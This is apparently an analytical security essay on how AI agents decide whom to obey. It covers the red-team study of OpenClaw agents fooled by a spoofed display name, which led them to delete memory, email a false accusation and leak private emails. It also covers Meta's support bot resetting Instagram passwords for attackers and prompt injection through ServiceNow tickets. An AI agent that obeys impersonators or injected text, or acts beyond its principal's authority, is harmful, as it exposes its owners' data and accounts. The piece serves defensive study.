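Hospitals faced a similar choice between refusing people who need access and trusting people who might abuse it, and many chose to review exceptions afterwards rather than approve them in advance. A doctor normally sees only their own patients' records. If an unconscious stranger arrives, the doctor can override the limit, usually by giving a reason, and the hospital later examines the override. This is called "breaking the glass", after the cover on a fire alarm.

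Reviewing overrides afterwards depends on their being rare enough to examine. Røstad and Edsberg (2006), in *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems Based on Audit Trails from Access Logs*, counted them in a Norwegian patient record system. In one month, staff used the override on the records of more than half the patients, and over 40% of users did so at least once. Røstad and Edsberg concluded that this was too common to be an exception. Many of the recorded reasons were standard phrases that explained little, and the log was too long to search for misuse.

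Most of those staff were probably doing their jobs. The normal permissions didn't match the way the hospitals worked, so staff routinely used the override. An employee snooping in a neighbour's record would have looked like one of thousands of legitimate users.

AI companies have good reason to put their main check before access rather than after it. A hospital can look up afterward whether the patient was in the building that night, and it can discipline the doctor because it employs them. Anthropic can't easily find out whether the owner of a distant server agreed to a test, and by the time it asks, someone may have copied the server's data. Blocking access in advance also does less harm in security testing, most of which can wait two weeks, than in an emergency ward. Break-ins often need a faster response, which makes Anthropic's two-day target for Defense Access important.

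The Norwegian figures are still a warning for both programmes. If normal safeguards refuse too much ordinary work, security teams will seek exemptions for everyone and leave them on. Daybreak's switch has the same weakness as the hospital's override button, because a busy analyst can start pressing it out of habit. Anthropic's caps limit how far an exemption can spread in the higher tiers, but Defense Access has no default cap on numbers.

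### Wrong refusals and unapproved users

Neither company reports in its guidance how many honest applicants it has turned away. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders were meeting high refusal rates across the leading models, which suggests why people apply. Both companies warn that their safeguards may still block permitted work after approval.

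OpenAI found a technical fault in its verification process that affected individual members of Daybreak Blue. It corrected the fault and removed access from the affected accounts. OpenAI called this "our error" and apologised, but the members had to apply again under the current rules with no guarantee of success. OpenAI hasn't said whether the fault let in people who didn't qualify.

An applicant whom OpenAI wrongly refuses can sometimes try again, but support staff can't overrule the decision or explain the checks behind it. Daybreak also isn't available in some regions. Anthropic lets unsuccessful applicants reapply after seven days and suggests that they bring stronger evidence. Its rules also exclude some competent people by design. An expert who works alone can't get Red Team Access, and a small firm without an accreditation or similar proof has to wait until it is a year old.

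The best-documented case of access by unapproved people concerns Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic considered too dangerous for general release because of its hacking abilities. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, which gave more than 40 selected technology firms and other institutions access to the model for defensive work. Two weeks later, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had gained access on the day of the announcement. Its sources were documents and an unnamed person familiar with the matter.

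Fortune (2026) reported that the group used the access of one of its members, who worked for an outside contractor. They also guessed the model's online address, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*. Guessing a restricted model's address shouldn't be enough to use it, just as guessing the name of a customer's AWS role shouldn't be enough to use that role. The reports don't establish exactly which check failed, but they suggest that being inside the contractor's environment mattered more for access than being on Anthropic's list of approved users.

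The group kept using Mythos regularly, but not for cybersecurity, according to Bloomberg's account as summarised in Arab News' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026). Anthropic replied that it was investigating a report of unauthorized access "through one of our third-party vendor environments". It had found no evidence that the incident reached its own systems, or that it went beyond the vendor's, according to Jungco's *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI* for the latter point. The known harm was therefore small, but the group had access to a restricted model for two weeks before the press reported it. Tech Brew (2026) noted that the group got access before CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency.

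This leak involved a restricted model, not an exemption from safeguards, but it resembles the danger Anthropic called unlikely in 2025, in which an outsider exploits a trusted party's access. Several of the October 2026 rules would make a repeat harder, including named teams, company-controlled devices and the ban on API keys in the higher tiers. These rules apply to the programme's customers, but a contractor that tests models for Anthropic has access for a different reason and needs separate, equally strict controls.

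### Governments as exempt users

Governments can apply to both programmes. Anthropic asks a government's testing team for much the same evidence as it asks of a company's in-house team, including confirmation that someone with authority over the systems approves each test. Governments can also decide who else gets access. After a US export order in June 2026 shut down other versions of Mythos, some early testers, including the security company Dragos and the network equipment maker Cisco, kept access to the preview. *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reports that ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, lost its access. Further verification would not have helped ENISA, because its identity and purpose were never in doubt.

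Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon was about how the military could use Claude, and again not about the customer's identity. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the government refused to accept any restrictions. In effect, the government claimed that its role entitled it to a complete exemption from the company's rules, while Anthropic denied that any customer's role could justify one. The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. A federal appeals court upheld the designation two to one on 25 September 2026, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026).

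The majority accepted the argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk, as the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The power to withdraw an exemption protects the public when a customer misuses a model, but on that reasoning it also endangers customers that depend on the exemption. In August, a federal court in California had ruled that a parallel designation under another law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. The National Security Agency, which belongs to the same department, was reportedly using Mythos during the dispute.

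## Agents that recognised their owners by display name

OpenAI and Anthropic give their exemptions to accounts they have checked. People who run their own agent usually have no such programme. They and everyone else reach the agent through ordinary chat services and email, so the agent has to work out which messages come from its owner.

In February 2026, twenty AI researchers spent two weeks trying to make agents of this kind fail. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) describe eleven main cases and five attempts that did not go as planned. They wanted to show that certain failures can happen, so they give no failure rates.

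The six agents ran on OpenClaw, open-source software that connects a language model to chat services, tools, a schedule and files that act as its memory. Each agent had its own virtual machine, managed its own email account and could use Discord, a group chat service. The researchers gave the agents unrestricted use of a command line and let them edit any file in their workspace, including their own operating instructions. Four agents used Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and two used Claude Opus 4.6.

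An agent's owner was the person who configured it, controlled the machine it ran on and could change or revoke its permissions. Anyone else was a non-owner. The owner role therefore carried very broad permissions, but the researchers put no restrictions on the agents' tools, so no tool checked who was making a request, and the model alone determined whether it came from the owner.

### A false owner in a new channel

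One of the agents, Ash, belonged to a researcher called Chris. On 10 February a non-owner repeatedly asked Ash for sensitive information about other people. Ash refused and said such requests should go to Chris. The non-owner then changed their Discord display name to "Chris" and tried again in the same channel. Discord also gives each account a permanent user ID. Ash noticed that the ID still belonged to the earlier account and refused again.

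The impostor then opened a private channel with Ash under the same false name. Ash could not see the earlier conversation or its own warnings about the account there. It accepted the impostor as Chris without further checks, mainly because of the name and the tone of the messages.

The impostor now had the owner's authority. Ash responded to a request to shut down and deleted the files that held its memory, tool settings, character and records of its dealings with people. The impostor also had Ash change its name and reassign administrative access. Shapira and colleagues call this a full compromise of the agent's identity and governance. It also meets the formal condition for a confused deputy, because Ash used its own permissions to make changes the impostor had no right to make.

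The same method worked again nine days later. A researcher posing as Ash's owner, Chris, told Ash about an invented emergency, accused someone of planning violence, and asked Ash to warn as many people as possible. Ash emailed its entire mailing list and others. It also tried to post the accusation on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, but couldn't because its account had been suspended for an unrelated reason. Within minutes, other participants who had never dealt with the impostor were asking about the message. The false accusation was more credible to them because it came from an agent they knew.

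Shapira and colleagues suggest writing the owner's permanent ID into the agent's system instructions so that the agent can check it in every channel. They warn that this fix is specific to Discord and is harder to apply when an agent works across services without stable IDs. In their view, an agent remains vulnerable to this attack whenever a new session begins if it relies on the identity a person presents rather than on cryptographic proof or several independent checks.

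The missing history probably mattered less than the missing ID, because a record of past suspicion helps only against accounts that have already behaved suspiciously. In the private channel, Ash needed a reliable record of which account belonged to Chris, and the suggested remedy implies that its instructions did not contain one. Even with the ID in its instructions, the check would depend on the model comparing it with the sender's ID. Code that made the comparison before running a tool would be more dependable.

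### A false owner whom the agents refused

Several researchers had tried to impersonate an owner before one succeeded. In one failed attempt, a researcher emailed two other agents, Doug and Mira, claiming to be their owner, Andy. The researcher wrote that an impostor had taken over Andy's Discord and email accounts and that the agents should stop listening to that person.

Both agents identified the email as an attempt at manipulation and refused. But they then asked for confirmation from Andy's Discord account, received a reply that it was still Andy, and treated this as proof. If someone really had stolen the account, as the email claimed, the thief would have given the same reply. The agents also discussed the email with each other and took their agreement as further support, although both relied on the same Discord account. They reached the right decision, but to detect a stolen account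 they would have needed to contact Andy some other way.

### Requests from people who were not owners

Researchers could often get the agents to comply without impersonating anyone. When a non-owner asked Doug and Mira to run commands, list and transfer files, and disclose emails that might be private, the agents did most of it without involving their owner, Andy. They also obeyed people from outside the laboratory whom Andy had never mentioned, though they refused requests that looked openly suspicious, such as one to hand over their configuration files. Doug refused to arrange a meeting with Andy for a non-owner, but revealed Andy's private email address in the process.

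The largest disclosure came from Ash. A researcher who was not its owner asked for email records, framing the request as urgent help with a technical problem. Ash listed the senders and subjects of 124 emails, most of them unrelated to the researcher. When the researcher asked for the contents, Ash supplied the text of nine emails, all unrelated to the researcher.

Another agent, Jarvis, refused a direct request for the US Social Security number in one of its owner's emails, but then passed on the whole email, which contained that number, a bank account number and medical details. In these cases the agents seem to have judged requests by how harmful they looked. Checking whether the requester was entitled to the information would have been more useful. A system that denied access by default, as Saltzer and Schroeder recommended, would have refused to release the nine emails, however harmless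 the request seemed.

The agents did give weight to an owner's role when the owner spoke up. In another case, a researcher complained that Ash had violated their privacy and got it to agree to leave the Discord server. Ash had been promising to leave for over an hour when Chris, its owner, told it that the server belonged to it and that it should remove anyone who wanted it to leave. Ash immediately agreed to stay. One message from the owner outweighed every concession the researcher had obtained, which helps explain why taking Chris's display name was so effective.

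### Permission lists that matched changeable names

OpenClaw lets the person who runs an agent list permitted senders, and the software checks each incoming message against the list before the agent acts on it. In 2026 the project disclosed that these lists could match names that people can change. On Telegram, the list accepted usernames, which one person can give up and another can then claim. On Slack and Discord, it could match display names.

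| Service and public record | Affected versions | Severity (CVSS 4.0) | Severity (CVSS 3.1) | Made public in 2026 | Known exploitation, according to CISA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telegram, CVE-2026-28480 | Before 2026.2.14 | 6.9 | 6.5 | 15 February | None (9 March) |
| Slack, CVE-2026-53823 | Before 2026.5.3 | 8.6 | 8.1 | 28 May | None (15 June) |
| Discord, CVE-2026-53849 | Before 2026.5.7 | 8.6 | 8.1 | 28 May | None (17 June) |

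CVE numbers identify flaws in a public catalogue, and CVSS rates their severity from 0 to 10. The figures come from VulnCheck, the security company that registered the flaws, in *OpenClaw < 2026.2.14* (2026) for Telegram, *OpenClaw < 2026.5.3* (2026) for Slack and *OpenClaw < 2026.5.7* (2026) for Discord. Each title gives the first safe version.

In all three cases an outsider could receive access that the list reserved for someone else. The scores differ mostly because VulnCheck rated the possible harm to private information and to the accuracy of data as low for Telegram and high for the other two. But the programming error was much the same, and the real harm depends on what a particular agent can do. An impostor can do far more damage through an agent with a command line and the owner's email than through one that only reports the weather.

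The Telegram fix makes the software accept only numeric sender IDs and reject usernames. According to GitHub's *OpenClaw Telegram allowlist authorization accepted mutable usernames* (2026), the project also added a warning for old lists that still contain usernames, and a repair command that tries to replace each username with the matching ID. The results should be checked, because if a username has already changed hands, the command would presumably insert the new holder's ID. For Slack, people who could not update immediately were advised to list permanent user IDs instead of names (GitHub, 2026).

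The project needed several attempts to remove the error. On 24 February the developer Peter Steinberger changed the software so that permission lists would match only IDs unless the person running it chose otherwise. OpenClaw's *Slack* (2026), the guide that accompanied the change, says the software still looked up listed names when it started and converted them to accounts where it could. But the Slack and Discord flaws remained until releases in May. In March, GitLab's *OpenClaw has a Discord `allowFrom` slug-collision authorization bypass* (2026) described a related mistake, in which the software simplified names before comparing them, so two different names could count as the same.

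Other chat services had the same problem. OSV's *OpenClaw < 2026.5.7* (2026), an entry in a database of open-source vulnerabilities, records it for Matrix with a severity of 7.7, and VulnCheck's *OpenClaw < 2026.5.3* (2026) records it for Zalo with a severity of 8.6. Each service has its own connection to OpenClaw, so fixing one did not fix the others. Name matching on Discord is now off by default, and OpenClaw keeps it only as an emergency option for compatibility. Its security guidance lists the equivalent settings for eight services among its dangerous options (OpenClaw).

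Nobody is known to have exploited the Telegram, Slack or Discord flaws against real users, but CISA made its findings within days of each flaw's entry in the catalogue. The one later indication for Telegram is a statistical forecast called EPSS, which in mid-November put the chance of exploitation in the following 30 days at about 0.24%. Misuse could also be hard to notice, because an impostor's messages would appear under the name of someone with permission to send them.

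### A model's guess and a wrong field in the code

OpenClaw had a list of permitted people that an administrator controlled, as Ferraiolo and Kuhn's rules require. But the software matched senders to the list by display name, and an outsider could change their own display name to match an entry. The external ID at AWS avoids this problem because the customer cannot choose the value that the vendor sends.

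This was a mistake in ordinary code, so a programmer could replace the name with the ID in the faulty comparison and write a test to catch the error if it returned. Ash's mistake had no equivalent line to correct. The same model checked the ID in one conversation and relied on the name in another. Its attention to tone fits Ye and colleagues' findings on writing style.

Fixing the software's check on who may send messages does not fix the model's check on who is speaking, or vice versa. The impostor in the study could already message Ash, so a list of permitted IDs would have made no difference if it included the impostor's real account. The model would still have had to work out whether the sender was Chris. Likewise, a model that never confused two people could do little if the software presented an outsider's message as coming from a permitted sender.

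An agent that serves several people therefore needs code that checks each sender's role as well as their right to send messages. OpenClaw partly offered this in February. Its Slack guide lists a setting that gives different senders different tools. The setting treats entries as account IDs unless the operator labels them otherwise. An owner could use this setting to reserve the command line for one account. An impostor who convinced the model that they were the owner might then still be unable to make it run a command.

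### Whether the trusted-operator model answers the study

OpenClaw's maintainers can reply to much of the study that nobody should use the software this way. OpenClaw's *Security trust model* supports one trust boundary for each gateway, the program that connects agents to chat services and tools. That boundary can contain a single operator or a team whose members trust one another. Everyone who can message an agent with tools shares its authority to use them. People who might act against each other need separate gateways, and ideally separate machines. An earlier version described a personal assistant for a single user, but it also accepted an agent shared within one company team and used only for business (OpenClaw).

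Under this model, Ash's disclosure of the 124 email records is not a flaw in OpenClaw, because the researcher could message Ash and so shared its authority to read the mailbox. The maintainers say they close reports without action when the reports assume hostile users on one gateway. They describe most failures as cases where "someone messaged the bot and the bot did what they asked".

Shapira and colleagues largely accept the point. In the web version of the study, they say that their setup ignored OpenClaw's security recommendations, under which untrusted people should not have direct access to channels such as Discord. They also say that the unrestricted command line departed from the default settings, and they call the result a "homebrewed" system for many agents and users. Their description of the setup contained no such caveat when they first published the study on 23 February. Citing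 the 124 records as evidence about a recommended OpenClaw installation therefore overstates the result.

The reply is less convincing on impersonation. An assistant with one trusted operator depends heavily on recognising that operator, and the maintainers put identity first in their order of defences, ahead of limits on what the agent can do. They also say that, for a single operator, the agent is meant to run commands without asking for approval by default. An outsider who passes the identity check may therefore face few other obstacles. The flaws in the permission lists could let an outsider reach an agent whose owner had never meant to share it. To their credit, the maintainers treated these flaws as vulnerabilities and fixed them, though they stated in the Slack advisory that the trusted-operator model had not changed.

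People also use the software in groups. Slack tells customers that installing the OpenClaw plugin makes the agent available by default to users in their workspace. OpenClaw's own February guide set a stricter default, requiring approval before a new person could send the agent direct messages. Current guidance supports group chats within a team whose members trust each other (OpenClaw), but a company's Slack workspace may include many more people. The invented firm's workspace would probably include both the temporary worker and the payroll officer.

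OpenClaw's security policy counts an agent's memory files as trusted because they sit on the operator's machine, and it excludes reports of attacks that require write access to them. In the study, however, non-owners changed those files just by talking to the agent. One researcher persuaded Ash to save a link to a set of rules that the researcher could keep editing from outside. About half the time, Ash refused to follow instructions added to the rules, but it eventually complied in every case, and at one point it removed people from the Discord server. The researcher didn't need access to Ash's machine, because Ash had write access and used it on the researcher's behalf.

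An owner can keep strangers out of a chat, so the maintainers could answer that such a person should never have been able to message Ash. But an assistant that reads its owner's email also reads text from strangers, even if it has only one user. The security policy assumes that hostile text can manipulate the model, and it relies on permissions, isolation and approval of commands to contain the damage. Commands run without approval by default, so an owner who keeps that setting lacks one of those protections.

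## Meta's support assistant and the Instagram account takeovers

In spring 2026, attackers took over thousands of Instagram accounts by telling Meta's support chatbot that the accounts were theirs. The chatbot served the owners of a vast number of accounts, whereas Ash, the agent deceived by someone using its owner's display name, had only one owner to recognise. Some of the people who most needed the chatbot couldn't log in to their accounts.

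In December 2025, Meta was testing the assistant on Facebook for tasks that included account recovery, according to its *Making it Easier to Access Account Support on Facebook and Instagram* (2025). It released the assistant on both services on 19 March 2026. In the announcement, Meta (2026) listed password resets among the things the assistant could do on Facebook and, "in the future, on Instagram". But Meta also said it had begun offering the assistant to people locked out of either service, starting with selected cases in the US and Canada. The Instagram takeovers a month later went through this help for locked-out users, which Meta calls High Touch Support in its breach notices.

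Meta had a good reason to automate account recovery. Regaining a valuable Instagram account could take weeks of exchanges with a ticketing system, according to a security blog quoted by Krebs on Security (2026).

### How long it lasted and who lost accounts

The Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) date the breach to 17 April and Meta's discovery of it to 31 May, a little over six weeks later. Misuse may have begun earlier. According to Quartz (2026), the news site 404 Media found that people were discussing the flaw on Telegram in March. This doesn't prove that anyone had used the flaw by then, so 17 April is still the best available starting date.

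Meta reported 20,225 affected people to Maine. Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general about 37 users there, calls its count an upper bound because some of the people who used the tool may have been the accounts' real owners. SecurityWeek reads the full total the same way, but this week in security's *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked* treats it as a minimum.

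The count covers accounts where someone reset the password through the tool, two-factor authentication was off, and an outsider probably got in. (Two-factor authentication requires something besides the password at login, such as a code from the owner's phone.) The count therefore leaves out accounts where a stranger reset the password but didn't log in. About 20,000 is a reasonable maximum for the number of accounts attackers entered, but they may have reset the passwords of more.

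The known victims include the beauty retailer Sephora, the security researcher Jane Manchun Wong, and John Bentivegna, the chief master sergeant of the US Space Force. Attackers put pro-Iranian images on Bentivegna's account and on the dormant account of the Obama White House. The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta’s AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts* notes that Meta confirmed the hack of the White House account but denied that the attackers used this method, though many reports treat that account as the leading example.

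Other attackers wanted short usernames, which collectors buy. The hackers who publicised the method claimed to have taken names worth more than half a million dollars. Wong told Reuters, in a story carried by Inside Retail, that it took five to ten minutes to get an account back. Some less prominent victims said they had no way to reach a human being, according to 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access*. Meta said it did not know what personal information, if any, the intruders had seen, but they had access to direct messages and dates of birth.

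### Whether two-factor authentication helped

Two-factor authentication appears to have protected accounts, although early reports said otherwise. Quartz wrote that the flaw let attackers bypass it, and The Decoder's *Hackers hijacked high-profile Instagram accounts by simply asking Meta's AI chatbot* said they had bypassed it entirely. But Meta told the attorneys general that an outsider who had reset a password could log in only if the owner had not turned on two-factor authentication. Krebs on Security reported that the hackers also said their method had failed against every account that used it. Their agreement with Meta is strong evidence that the protection worked, because Meta had an interest in playing down the flaw while people advertising a hacking method had an interest in exaggerating it.

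The early reports may have confused two kinds of code. Meta's system sent a one-time code to the email address the requester supplied. *Meta's AI Support Bot Is Giving Hackers Access* (Tangermann, 2026) described this as letting the hackers complete two-factor authentication. But that code only confirmed the new address. At login, Instagram still required the separate second factor that an owner sets up in advance.

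Two-factor authentication seems to have stopped this method in general, but it may not have protected every account. Android Authority's *Instagram accounts continue to be hacked* reports Wong's statement that attackers had taken a secondary account with two-factor authentication turned on. Nobody has published an explanation, and the attackers may have used another route.

### Whether takeovers continued after the fix

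Meta's spokesman Andy Stone said on Monday 1 June that the company had resolved the issue. On Tuesday more users reported losing their accounts, and people on Telegram claimed that the method still worked, according to The Next Web's summary of reporting by TechCrunch. Android Authority relayed an unconfirmed claim that Meta had removed a button from the app but left the faulty service behind it running.

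In its letter of 5 June, Meta described a more thorough response. It wrote that on 31 May it had disabled the tool, taken the faulty code out of service and cancelled every outstanding reset link the code had produced. It also required a security check on all potentially affected accounts before anyone could use them.

Some of Tuesday's complaints probably came from this clean-up. Stone had said that people might receive password reset notices or face security questions, and an owner who couldn't log in might reasonably suspect a hacker. Continued sales of stolen usernames are also weak evidence that the attacks continued, since the sellers could have taken them in May. Neither explanation accounts for Wong's report of two incidents after the announcement. The published evidence is not enough to determine whether the original flaw was still open on 2 June, or whether attackers were using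 stolen access or a different weakness.

### Proof of the wrong thing

The assistant could start a password reset for an Instagram account, but the person in the chat had no right to reset a stranger's password. When the assistant started the reset at that person's request, the case met all four parts of Gallo's condition for a confused deputy, as did the case of Hardy's compiler overwriting the billing file. Malwarebytes' *Meta’s AI support bot happily handed Instagram accounts to hackers* (2026) also uses the term "confused deputy".

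Meta's system did ask for some evidence, but most of it had little to do with ownership:

| Evidence | What it shows | Tied to the account before the request? |
|---|---|---|
| A statement that the account is theirs | That the person typed it | No |
| A location near the owner's | Roughly where the connection seems to come from | Loosely |
| A code from an address they have just supplied | Control of that address | No |
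| A code from the address already on the account | Control of the owner's mailbox | Yes |
| A code from the owner's authenticator app | Possession of the owner's device | Yes |

The attackers could supply everything in the first three rows. Location is an out-of-band role signal, and Meta had said in December that its systems were getting better at recognising familiar places. Engadget's *Meta's AI support chatbot made it ridiculously easy for hackers* reported that the assistant appeared to rely on location. But people in the same town share a location, and a connection can appear to come from a place other than its true origin.

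The code sent to the new address looked more like a real security check. It showed that whoever typed it could read mail at that address, but not that they owned the Instagram account.

The missing rule is short. Write E(a) for the set of email addresses registered to account a at the moment the request arrives. The service may send a reset link for a to address e only if:

e ∈ E(a)

Most news reports said that the assistant attached the new address to the account, but Meta wrote that the system sent a reset link to an address with no connection to the account. If a service adds the new address before checking the list, every request passes. As with Ferraiolo and Kuhn's roles, a request must not be able to change the list it is checked against.

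### A credulous model or a missing check

Ian Goldin, a threat researcher at the network company Lumen, told Krebs on Security that AI support bots are as easy to persuade as human support staff, whom con artists have long talked into granting access. Engin Kirda, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, told Reuters that scammers who used to target people now target AI agents. If the takeovers happened because the model was too easily persuaded, Meta could train it on examples of impostors, instruct it to ask for better evidence and have it pass unusual requests to a person.

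Others blame the service behind the model. "The model was given privileged actions without privileged access controls," Brian Westnedge of the security company Red Sift told Reuters. Stack Overflow's *AI agents are a confused deputy with the keys to your kingdom* argues that a more capable model in the same position would have given away the same accounts. On this view, the service should refuse a reset without proof of ownership, no matter which model requests it or how convincing the conversation was.

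Meta's own explanation supports the second view. The company wrote that the tool "worked properly and functioned as intended" and that a bug in a separate code path had skipped the comparison between the address supplied and the address on file. Meta is investing heavily in AI, which gives it a reason to blame other software, and it hasn't published the instructions it gave the model. But it is also admitting that its ordinary software lacked a basic check. If the designers meant the model to pass the address along and the service to verify it, the model broke no rule, and training it to follow its instructions more faithfully would not have prevented the takeovers.

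If the address check had worked, even a model that accepted every false claim could have sent reset links only to addresses the owners had registered. Without the check, the outcome would have depended on each conversation, even if the model had been better at rejecting false claims. A model that rejected 99% of them would still have given away about 200 accounts if attackers had tried once on each of the 20,225, and they could have tried again with a more convincing story. Experiments by Yao and colleagues with false claims of a supervisor's approval suggest that some models would reject a smaller share.

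The first view is still partly right. Stack Overflow concedes that a human support worker might have noticed a stranger redirecting a celebrity's recovery email and refused. Companies often leave such judgements to staff and never write them into software, so the check disappears when an agent takes over. But human judgement wasn't a dependable safeguard, since thieves used to steal the same kinds of username by bribing people at phone companies. Suspicion is most useful as a second layer, when the formal proof has been stolen. A thief who controls the owner's mailbox would pass the address check, and only something unusual about the request might give them away.

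Some of the experts Reuters interviewed described the weakness as prompt injection. Willison (2026), in *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access*, thought the case hardly qualified, and he was right about the main attack. The request came openly from the person in the chat, who was entitled to ask for help, and not from a hidden instruction or a web page or email written to mislead the model. An honest owner locked out of an old mailbox might have typed nearly the same words. A filter for injected commands would therefore have found nothing to block, and one strict enough to block this request would also have blocked locked-out owners, whom the tool was meant to help. Malwarebytes mentions an unconfirmed report of a later attack that did try to manipulate the model, for which a filter might have been more relevant.

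Meta's promised fix follows the second view. The company said that before relaunching the tool, it would make the recovery system verify email addresses against existing account information before starting any reset. It also began reviewing similar recovery processes across its services. The letter doesn't mention any change to the model.

### Noticing sooner

The average was about 450 accounts a day, though the daily number probably varied, since the instructions spread widely only towards the end. Stack Overflow recommends that companies record the principal, session and prompt behind each action an agent takes. Someone watching such records might have seen the tool sending reset links day after day to addresses that had never belonged to the accounts.

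In its March announcement, Meta had already described an early test in which a new AI system stopped a takeover after detecting a login from a new location, a changed password and edits to the profile. Meta hasn't said whether that system was monitoring Instagram during these weeks. A reset through Meta's own support tool, apparently from the owner's area, would have given the system fewer signs to detect.

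### Recovery without a login

Stack Overflow proposes that the service take the requester's identity from an authenticated session that the chat cannot influence, and check that this person owns the account. This is a good rule for an agent that serves logged-in customers. In the week Meta disabled the recovery tool, it launched a Business Agent that can take payments and act for a company in its sales and support systems. If a customer asks such an agent for a refund, the payment service can look up who is logged in, confirm that this person placed the order, and refund only the card used to pay. The agent needs broad authority to serve everyone, but each action then depends on the rights of the customer who asked.

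The rule doesn't work for someone who is locked out, because that person has no authenticated session. The service has to use evidence it already has from the owner, such as a registered email address, a phone number or a known device. Meta's repair does this, but a strict match with the email address on file will also turn away owners who have lost access to that mailbox, so they need another route. Meta had added an optional selfie video to its recovery process in December, although Malwarebytes reported that attackers had apparently used faked videos to pass extra checks. A service could also notify the old address and wait several days for an objection before changing anything. That would give most owners time to stop a thief, but it would bring back some of the delay that Meta built the assistant to remove.

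## Low-privilege text read by high-privilege agents: ServiceNow and Cline

The attackers in Meta's case made their requests to the assistant directly. A person can also influence an agent they have no access to by writing text that it will read while working for somebody else. A researcher did this in tests on ServiceNow, whose software large organisations use for internal requests such as ordering equipment or resetting a password. The same weakness probably led to an unauthorised release of Cline, a programming tool.

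### A support ticket that an administrator's agents read

ServiceNow's Now Assist product includes AI agents that read and act on support tickets. In November 2025, AppOmni, a company that sells security monitoring for business software, published tests by Aaron Costello, its head of security research at the time. Costello set up two of ServiceNow's ready-made agents so that only an administrator could use them. One sorted tickets into categories, and the other could read, create and change records, including tickets. He also created a user who could file tickets but couldn't read anyone else's.

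That user filed a ticket whose description contained instructions for an agent. When the administrator had the sorting agent process the ticket, the sorting agent enlisted the record agent, and the contents of a restricted ticket ended up in the user's ticket, where the user could read them. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout. In other tests, Costello got an agent to give a user the administrator role and, where email was set up, to send information outside the organisation.

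The agents had the administrator's permissions because the administrator had started the task. Each step was allowed, since an administrator may read the restricted ticket and edit the user's. The software never checked the permissions of the ticket's author. If the ticket counts as a request, the case meets Gallo's formal condition for a confused deputy.

ServiceNow's *Understand the Now Assist AI agents*, a guide from October 2025, presents running tools under the logged-in user's identity as a way to make agents accountable. This rule is sensible when the logged-in user is the one making the request, as the invented firm's temporary worker was. But it gives no protection when a privileged user's agent reads text written by a less privileged user, such as a ticket. The logs that ServiceNow describes record the name of the agent that acted, so an investigator would still have to work out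 that the instruction came from the ticket's author.

### Which defaults mattered

The sorting agent couldn't have done much harm alone. It reached the record agent through a feature called agent discovery, which lets an agent that can't finish a task get help from another. According to AppOmni, discovery depended on three settings, all on by default:

- The language model had to support discovery, and both of the models that customers could choose for conversations did.
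- The agents had to be on the same team. Agents that an organisation published to the same chat channel joined one team automatically.
- The agents had to be marked as discoverable, which happened when someone published them.

A background component called the orchestrator then chose a suitable agent from the team. AppOmni says most users, and even administrators, didn't know the orchestrator existed.

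ServiceNow told Costello that the behaviour was intended and updated its documentation to explain the settings. "This discovery is alarming because it isn't a bug in the AI," Costello said, calling it the expected result of certain default options (The Hacker News, 2025).

ServiceNow's reply is accurate but incomplete. Each feature worked as designed, and customers could turn discovery off or rearrange the teams, but the defaults left them to find a danger that few of them knew about. Following Saltzer and Schroeder's advice to deny access by default would have kept agents apart until an administrator connected them. AppOmni sells a product that monitors such settings, so it has an interest in stressing them, and its disclosure describes only tests, not an attack on a customer. Neither point weakens the finding that the defaults allowed the leak.

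### A ServiceNow flaw that allowed direct impersonation

In January 2026, AppOmni described a different flaw in ServiceNow, CVE-2025-12420, that let an outsider with no account act as any user whose email address they knew. ServiceNow had added connections that let outside AI agents communicate with its own, and it shipped them with the same secret on every customer's system. The software linked anyone who supplied that secret and a user's email address to that user's account, without asking for a password or second factor.

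In a demonstration, Costello posed as an administrator and had the record agent create a new account with the administrator role. The agent's tool was in supervised mode, which requires a person's confirmation before each change, so the agent asked for it. Costello confirmed, still posing as the administrator.

AppOmni judged the impersonation fairly minor without the agents, because an outsider could do little more than send misleading messages to support staff. With the record agent, the same outsider could take full control of a customer's system.

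MITRE's *CVE-2025-12420* (2026) rates the flaw critical, at 9.3 out of 10. AppOmni reported it on 23 October 2025, and on 30 October ServiceNow fixed most of the systems it hosts, according to CyberScoop's *ServiceNow patches critical AI platform flaw that could allow user impersonation*. Customers who ran the software themselves had to install the update. ServiceNow said it had no evidence of exploitation before the fix, and CISA recorded none on 14 January 2026, two days after the flaw became public.

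ServiceNow also replaced the shared secret and removed the record agent. AppOmni warned that customers might have built equally powerful agents or equally weak connections. It had also found that people with the right permissions could run an active agent even if nobody had deployed it to a chat channel, so it advised customers to switch off agents they no longer used.

The problems in the two disclosures need different fixes. In the ticket test, ServiceNow's software correctly identified both the administrator and the user, so stronger login checks would not have helped. With CVE-2025-12420, the software misidentified the person, and requiring a second authentication factor when it linked accounts would have stopped the impersonation.

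### Cline's issue helper

Cline is an open-source programming agent whose developers have announced five million installations. They manage its code on GitHub, where the public can report bugs by posting "issues". On 21 December 2025, they added an automated helper, built on Anthropic's Claude, to read and respond to each new issue. Anyone with a GitHub account could start the helper by posting an issue, and the helper could run commands on the temporary machine where it worked.

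Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) explains that the helper could read the project's code and write to issues, but couldn't change the code. However, it shared a cache (files GitHub stores to speed up later jobs) with the job that published Cline's nightly test versions. Someone who took control of the helper through an issue could tamper with files that the publishing job would later use, and that job had access to the credentials for publishing Cline.

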